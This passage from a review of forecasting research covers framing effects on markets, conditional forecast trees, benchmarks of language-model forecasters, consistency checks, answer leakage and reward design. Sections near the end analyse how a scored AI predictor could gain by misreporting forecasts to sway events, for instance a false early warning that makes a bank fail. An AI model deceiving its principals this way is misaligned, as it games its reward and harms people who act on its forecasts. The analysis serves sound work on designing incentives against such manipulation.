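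Markets might remove such errors, because traders can profit from correcting them. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) tested this with two experiments and two sets of market records. The Journalist's Resource gives the main figures under the same title.

In a laboratory experiment, 192 people traded contracts on financial, sporting and weather events. The researchers divided each range of possible results into four intervals. One group saw the two highest intervals combined into a single contract, and another saw the two lowest combined. For the temperature in Münster, Germany, the contract for 20°C to 23.9°C traded at 35 cents on the dollar and the one for 24°C and above at 50 cents, a total of 85 cents. The group that saw a single contract for 20°C and above priced it at 71 cents.

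On average, two separate contracts cost 27 cents more than the combined one for financial events, 23 cents more for sport and 15 cents more for weather. Each group had three contracts, so the equal share was one third for the combined contract and two thirds for the separate pair. In the simple model, the 27-cent gap implies a weight of about 80% on equal shares, and even the 15-cent gap implies 45%.

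The two groups traded separately, so nobody could make a safe profit by buying the combined contract and selling its parts. A market that listed all the contracts side by side would probably have smaller gaps. But the effect also appeared in a game in which 456 people bet on basketball wins and World Cup goals over several weeks. The sum of their own probability estimates for separate intervals exceeded the estimate for the combined interval by a median of 20 percentage points in basketball and 15 in football.

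The market records fit the same pattern, although they are not experiments. In 153 markets on economic statistics, prices predicted the figures reasonably well but leaned towards equal probabilities. Caltech's *Psychology influences markets* describes the traders as well-informed people at major financial institutions. In nine years of horse races, bettors overrated outsiders more when fewer horses ran. The model predicts this, because each horse's equal share of the probability is 20% with five runners but 8% with twelve. Sonnemann and colleagues acknowledge that other theories could explain any one of the four results, but argue that none explains all of them.

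Wording can have a similar effect even when the question contains no list. "Will Sunday be hotter than any other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, while "Will the hottest day of next week be Sunday?" suggests seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated a set of experiments from 2003 on such wordings with 603 Americans and mostly confirmed the original findings. However, according to a review published by Peer Community In, a peer-review service, seven of the eleven effects were in the same direction but smaller, and two were indistinguishable from zero. The bias is probably real, but the older studies may be a poor guide to its size.

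### Putting the larger question back together

Precise short-term questions give a decision-maker many small answers but don't answer the large question. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* quotes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of questions whose answers would indicate early on which of several imagined futures is emerging. For example, a central bank worried about a financial crisis might ask about deposit withdrawals, emergency loans and credit ratings over the next six months.

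A cluster does not show how much each answer should change the overall forecast. To show this, the forecasting site Metaculus offers conditional pairs, in which forecasters estimate how likely one event is if another happens and how likely it is if the other does not. Metaculus' *Introducing conditional pairs* (2023) calls the condition the "parent" and the event that depends on it the "child". An example in *Metaculus introduces new conditional pair forecast questions* is how likely Alphabet, which owns Google, is to decline if Microsoft's Bing gains at least 5% of the search market, and how likely if Bing does not.

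Two people might both give Bing a 50% chance of reaching 5% and Alphabet a 40% chance of declining. The first thinks Bing makes no difference to Alphabet, so their forecast of a decline is 40% whether or not Bing reaches 5%. The second gives 60% if Bing reaches 5% and 20% if it does not. They would give the same answers to separate questions about Bing and Alphabet, but their conditional forecasts show that news about Bing should change only the second person's forecast for Alphabet. As with the conditional markets used to advise decision-makers, a link between two events does not prove that one causes the other.

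McCaslin and colleagues combined several such links into conditional trees. The root of a tree is the current estimate for an "ultimate question", in their case whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Each branch is an event that would raise or lower this estimate. In hour-long interviews, 21 experts and three superforecasters named events that were at least 10% likely and would change their minds. The researchers turned these interviews into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these quick judgements, along with others, to choose a shorter list for more careful forecasts.

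One measure of how informative a question is looks at how much its answer is expected to change the forecast of the ultimate question. It accounts for both the size of the change and the chance that it will happen.

| Indicator | Chance of the indicator | Chance of failure if it happens | Chance of failure if it does not | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rating agency downgrades the bank | 20% | 30% | 5% | 14% |
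| The police arrest the bank's directors | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 6% |

Uncertainty, measured here as the expected logarithmic penalty of an honest forecast, is 0.325 before either indicator is known. Learning whether there has been a downgrade lowers it to an average of 0.281, a 14% reduction. An arrest would be far more alarming, but it is so unlikely that asking about it usually reveals little.

The next table gives this percentage for some of the AI questions. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 17%.

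| Indicator | Source | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking or other services by 2030 | Interviews | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers must disable a power-seeking AI by 2050 | Interviews | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| No AI with human-level general abilities is shown to be aligned by 2070 | Interviews | 0.4% | 14.7% |
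| AI reaches parity with human intelligence | Forecasting site | 0.1% | 4.2% |

For the superforecasters, questions from the interviews that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites. For later dates the ratio was eleven, but this difference was not statistically significant. Part of the advantage comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked some interview questions because the same superforecasters had already rated them as informative in the quick round, but picked the comparison questions for their popularity.

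The experts' ratings are less favourable to the method. Of the six longer-term questions they rated, the one from a forecasting site came third. The first round of filtering also worked badly here. Colleagues trying to predict the experts' views had ranked one 2030 question in the bottom half, but the experts rated it second-best of seven. Only four to six experts rated each question, so none of these rankings is secure.

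On average, the experts expected a question resolving in 2030 to remove 0.6% of their uncertainty about extinction, and one resolving between 2050 and 2070 to remove 5.9%. Forecasters therefore learn little about the distant future from questions that must resolve soon, even when those questions are written to be informative. All these figures are predictions of how people would change their minds, and nobody can check them until the events occur.

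Trees can recover some of the information about combinations of events that is lost when questions are asked separately. McCaslin and colleagues asked the superforecasters for the risk of extinction under all 16 combinations of yes and no for four leading indicators. This was laborious even for four events, and they suggest using language models to reduce the work. The public can now forecast part of the tree on Metaculus, where *Conditional Trees* (2024) lists the ultimate question, four indicators and a conditional pair for each indicator. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* proposes that people borrow one another's trees and fill in their own probabilities, which would show whether they disagree about the probabilities or about which events matter.

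### Which lessons could apply to machines

The loss from rounding follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any predictor that can distinguish a 90% chance from a 98% chance. The informativeness measure is also arithmetic and needs only a set of consistent probabilities. Near-miss scoring works through incentives, so it should affect any predictor that tries to raise its score.

Partition dependence has a psychological cause that language models need not share, but they could pick up the same habit from the human-written text they learn from. Training on scored forecasts should weaken it, because shifting probabilities towards an equal split across the options worsens the expected score. Reporting 18% instead of 10%, for example, adds 0.0064 to the expected Brier penalty. But this correction might not carry over to kinds of question missing from the training.

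A predictor that misreports to influence an event differs from a careless forecaster because misreporting improves its score. Multiplying every reward by ten would give the careless forecaster more reason to think harder, but it would not change which report earns the manipulative predictor the best score. Accuracy in tournaments therefore doesn't show that a predictor will report honestly when people act on its answers.

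This difference matters for question clusters. One tournament entrant among thousands has almost no effect on events, but a central bank might put a cluster of questions to a single AI and publish the answers, which could affect what happens. The events in a good cluster are closely linked, so a false forecast of one could make several others easier to predict, as in the example of the court case and the two bank runs. If the central bank adds up the scores, the links that make the cluster informative also raise the score the AI can gain by lying.

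## How question form affects language-model forecasters

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as top human forecasters. But most of the evidence comes from yes-or-no questions, and a model's answers can still depend on how a principal words and divides questions.

### Accuracy by question type

ForecastBench asks two kinds of yes-or-no question. Dataset questions come from templates filled in with statistics such as share prices, and market questions come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, a system from Cassi AI became the first to score above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute's *How well can large language models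 predict the future?* had projected parity slightly later, in late 2026. The best model at the time of that projection was GPT-4.5, with a Brier penalty of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081.

Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do now. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to comparing a two-year-old human score with AI systems that keep improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself says its estimate becomes less reliable over time.

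ForecastBench also gives entrants the current market price with each market question. A program that copied this price would have done better than most entrants. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price by August, and that none had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of tests.

Metaculus compares bots and people on the same live questions, which come in several types. The table shows how a team of leading bots scored against a team of professional forecasters. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

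| Question type | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 | Questions in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.5 | 63 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 | 9 |
| Numerical | −23.2 | +3.5 | 21 |

The bots did worst on multiple-choice questions both times, but nine questions are too few to show a lasting weakness. Metaculus warns against relying on these comparisons. The question types also covered different events, so the table does not isolate the effect of question form.

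The overall gap between professionals and bots has almost closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, far too small a lead to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August in the Summer Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to both people and bots.

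Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025, apparently because they did not fully grasp the idea of a condition. A year later, experts still thought AI was worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, but would not guess how it compared with an average smart person.

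The institute is preparing a new benchmark and also plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game. Unlike a central bank deciding on a loan, researchers using the game can observe the results of both options, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times.

### Contradictory answers to separate questions

A principal can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other before any outcome is known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses ten rules that coherent forecasts must obey. For example, the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B if A happens must equal the chance of both.

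They measured violations by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that only one can win. A trader could sell the model a contract on each party for $0.60 that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, for a profit of at least $0.20.

Their version of this measure uses the logarithmic rule, so it penalises contradictions more heavily near 0% and 100%. If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, the total is 10 points away from 100% and the guaranteed profit is 0.01. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also 10 points off, but the profit is 0.057.

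OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, reached the 0.01 threshold on 58% of pairs of opposite questions taken from forecasting sites. More consistent models tended to be more accurate. Inconsistency on the rule about A and B had a correlation with the Brier penalty of 0.92 on these questions and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so that check is a poor guide to accuracy. A model can also be consistent without being accurate, since one that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks.

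Later models still contradict themselves, some much more than others. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, about the next day's return on a stock. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about every combination of them, 14 events in total, in separate sessions.

In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a return would fall in one range, 38.33% that it would fall in the next, and 81.67% that it would fall in either. If $1 contracts were priced at these probabilities, a trader could buy the first two for 78.33 cents and sell the combined one for 81.67 cents. The payouts would always cancel out, so the trader would keep 3.34 cents, or 1.1 cents per contract. The answers have to move by the same amount to become coherent, with the first two each rising by 1.1 percentage points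 and the third falling by 1.1.

On this measure, the average error ranged from 0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier penalties between 0.197 and 0.216. A principal choosing between two similarly accurate models could therefore get far more contradictions from one than from the other.

Contradictions also increased when the questions were more closely linked. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions about two stocks. In each set, four questions were about one stock and four were about combinations of the two. In some sets, the four combinations together made up one of the single-stock events, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. GPT-OSS-120B's average error was 0.1 points higher in these sets than in the others. In a similar test with one stock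 over two days, the error was 0.2 points higher in the linked sets.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) concluded more favourably that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested events correctly. The disagreement may be partly about how large an error must be to matter, since few principals would notice an error of 0.2 points but one of 20 points could reverse a decision.

### Asking together or reconciling afterwards

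Contradictions almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in a single query. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped, but pairing less closely related events made the contradictions worse. They tested only this model, and only on stock returns.

Asking all the questions at once makes it natural to give the predictor one total score. In the court example, the total score rewarded the predictor for misreporting the ruling to make two bank runs easier to predict. Scoring one answer chosen at random would not help, because the predictor's expected reward would still be the average score of all its answers.

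Using separate predictors with separate rewards avoids this incentive but can produce severe contradictions. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which four specialist models each estimated the chance that the largest US AI start-up to go public in 2026 would come from a different sector: infrastructure, model labs, applications or anything else. None had information showing that the four sectors covered every possibility, and their estimates added up to 250%. Human forecasters also tend to give too much probability to the parts of an event when they judge each part separately.

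Kotawala combined different models' answers to 1,876 groups of related questions. Between 33% and 94% of the groups had contradictory answers, and the contradictions were worst when the questions in a group split a full list of outcomes between them. Telling the models about this split did not solve the problem.

A fixed formula can remove the contradictions by moving the answers as little as possible. If two models each give their own party a 60% chance, the formula changes both answers to 50%. If the true chances are 60% and 40%, this correction reduces the total squared error from 0.04 to 0.02. Kotawala proves that this total can't rise if the true probabilities obey the rules the formula enforces. But the first answer, which was exactly right, is now wrong by 10 percentage points, so a principal who cares only about that party is worse off.

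Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used the reasoning behind answers to reconcile them. For each ForecastBench question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the opposite question, a set of alternatives and a series of broader or narrower versions. A forecaster built on GPT-5.1 answered each question separately. A smaller model, trained for the task, then read all the answers and their reasoning and revised the probabilities. The table compares this method with others.

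| Method | Change in Brier penalty | Change in contradictions among opposites and alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Fixed formula | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model asked to reconcile the answers | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model's advantage came largely from the reasoning. Without the reasoning, the Brier penalty fell by only 2.7%. Paleka and colleagues had earlier corrected a model's answers with arithmetic alone, which made the answers more consistent on the targeted rules but not reliably more accurate.

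The principal should score each answer before reconciling it. Suppose a predictor believes that a party has a 60% chance of winning and expects a second predictor to give the party's opponent 60% too. The formula will average the first predictor's report with the 40% implied by the second. If the principal scores the result, the first predictor does best by reporting 80%, because the average is then 60%. Reconciling the answers only after scoring them removes this incentive. (A trained reconciler like the one in Yuan and colleagues' system is also a predictor, so the principal has to consider its incentives as well.)

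### Irrelevant details and extra instructions

Small additions to a question can make a model's answers less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added a short personal note, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way," to questions about stock returns. Most of the seven notes significantly increased GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions. The largest increases came from an optimistic note and from one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%.

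A note about optimism could contain real information about a stock, but the model's probabilities should still have been consistent with one another. A principal that wants coherent answers should therefore keep its hopes and guesses out of the question.

Relevant information had mixed effects. The answers became more coherent when the researchers counted how often past returns had fallen in each range, but less coherent when they told the model to do the counting itself. Naming the company or adding a news headline also increased contradictions. Averaging several answers to the same question helped only slightly, because the model gave the same answer on all five attempts 95% of the time.

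Some forecasting systems break a question into smaller ones before answering it. Cassi AI's system does this, but it also searches for recent information and combines several models, so its high score does not show how much the smaller questions help.

### Questions that give away the answer

Waiting for events is slow, so developers often test models on questions about events that have already happened, but after the models' training data ends. In such a back-test, the question may contain information that nobody had before the event.

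For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write questions from about 248,000 news articles. Over 40% of the questions left after an initial selection contained their own answers. A second model rewrote or rejected most of these, and a text search removed the rest. When the researchers trained a model on 30,000 of the unfiltered questions, its forecasts got worse, possibly because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

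A question can also reveal something just by existing. One of their examples asks which company the US government will buy a stake of more than 5% in by September 2025. If a developer writes this question after the purchase, the model can infer from it that there was one. A real forecaster would also have had to consider that the government might buy nothing.

Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 banks fail. A developer uses news reports to write a question about each failure, then adds 20 questions about banks that survived. A model that always answers 50% will look well calibrated on this test, but someone who asks about an ordinary bank should be told 2%. Paleka and colleagues noted that most questions written from news articles resolve "yes". To reduce this bias, they had a model create similar questions that might resolve "no" by changing key details, such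 as the names involved.

Web search is another way for later information to reach a model. Chandak and colleagues point out that publishers update articles after the stated date, and that later events can affect search rankings. They used a fixed news archive instead and gave the model only articles published at least a month before the answer was due. Yuan and colleagues relied on a search company's date filter, so later information may have improved their forecasts, although it would have affected them both before and after reconciliation.

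*AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a back-test in which an AI system scored 0.108 and superforecasters 0.111. The system's developers had found leaks in 1.65% of its search results, and the review concluded that nobody had yet ruled out leaks or chance as the reason for such scores. Live tournaments such as those run by Metaculus avoid leaks because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made.

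### Training on yes-or-no and open-ended questions

Yes-or-no questions are harder for a model to learn from because it can answer them correctly by luck. Suppose a model uses good and bad reasoning equally often. If good reasoning gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 70% of the time and bad reasoning 50%, bad reasoning produces 42% of the correct answers, and training that rewards correct answers will reinforce the bad reasoning too. On an open-ended question such as "Who will be the next prime minister?", good reasoning might be right 30% of the time and bad reasoning 2%, so bad reasoning would produce only 6% of the correct answers.

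Luck still affects scores when a question asks for a probability. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier penalty only 0.01 lower than a forecast of 60%. The 60% forecast scores better whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. The average difference would reach twice its standard error after about 340 such questions.

Chandak and colleagues compared the two question types by training the same model, Qwen3-8B, on three sets of 20,000 questions. The table shows its scores on open-ended questions. Higher is better, and a model that always reports no confidence in its answer scores zero.

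| Training questions | Score on open-ended questions |
|---|---|
| None | −0.009 |
| Yes-or-no only | 0.004 |
| Half of each | 0.065 |
| Open-ended only | 0.086 |

Training on the open-ended set did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, but training on either of the other two sets did. A mixture of the two question forms was therefore the best compromise. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of question form, because the yes-or-no training questions came from Manifold and covered five years, while the open-ended ones came from *Forbes* articles.

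The researchers trained their final model on about 52,000 open-ended questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions. The 8-billion-parameter model scored better than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 new open-ended questions. Training also reduced its contradictions by 15% overall on Paleka and colleagues' measure, although contradictions between its answers to opposite questions rose by 46%.

### What the reward encourages

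The reward also affects which answers a model gives. For open-ended questions, Chandak and colleagues asked for a best guess and the probability that it was right. They first tried a rule described earlier, which adds 1 point for a correct answer to the Brier score for the stated confidence. An honest predictor with confidence p has an expected score of p², so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of only 0.0025. A model trained this way answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

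Adding a further point for a correct answer raises the expected reward to p + p². The same guess now has an expected reward of 0.0525, 21 times as much as before. The extra point does not depend on the stated confidence, so reporting confidence honestly still maximizes the expected reward when the forecast has no influence on the outcome. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time and became more accurate. When the researchers rewarded correctness alone, the model's stated confidence became so unreliable that it scored below zero.

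For yes-or-no questions, developers often use the ordinary Brier rule. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes penalizing a missing or unreadable answer by either 1, the maximum, or 0.25, the penalty for a forecast of 50%. With the 0.25 penalty, a model whose best estimate is 50% scores no worse if it fails to answer.

Rewards that work well in training can create stronger incentives to influence events. Suppose a predictor's best guess has a 50% chance of being right if it reports 50% confidence, and each extra percentage point of confidence it reports raises that chance by 0.2 points. The table shows what a predictor that accounts for this influence should report.

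| Reward | Best-scoring confidence | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Brier rule | 50% | 50% |
| Brier rule plus 1 point for a correct answer | 67% | 53% |
| Brier rule plus 2 points for a correct answer | 83% | 57% |

The Brier curve is flat at 50%, so the ordinary rule gives the predictor no incentive to push either way from there. The extra points reward it for making its own answer come true. With an open-ended question, it can also search any number of possible answers for one that becomes likely once people hear it. These incentives would matter if developers trained a model on events that its own published forecasts had influenced.

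Repeated forecasts add another incentive. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains agents to forecast on a series of dates and rewards them for their total score. If people acted on such an agent's forecasts, a false early warning that made a bank fail could raise the agent's score on every later forecast about that bank.

The benchmarks and training studies described here cannot show whether a model would give such a warning, because they use past events or events that a single entrant can hardly affect. Hudson's experiments did let forecasts influence outcomes, but only in a small simulated world.
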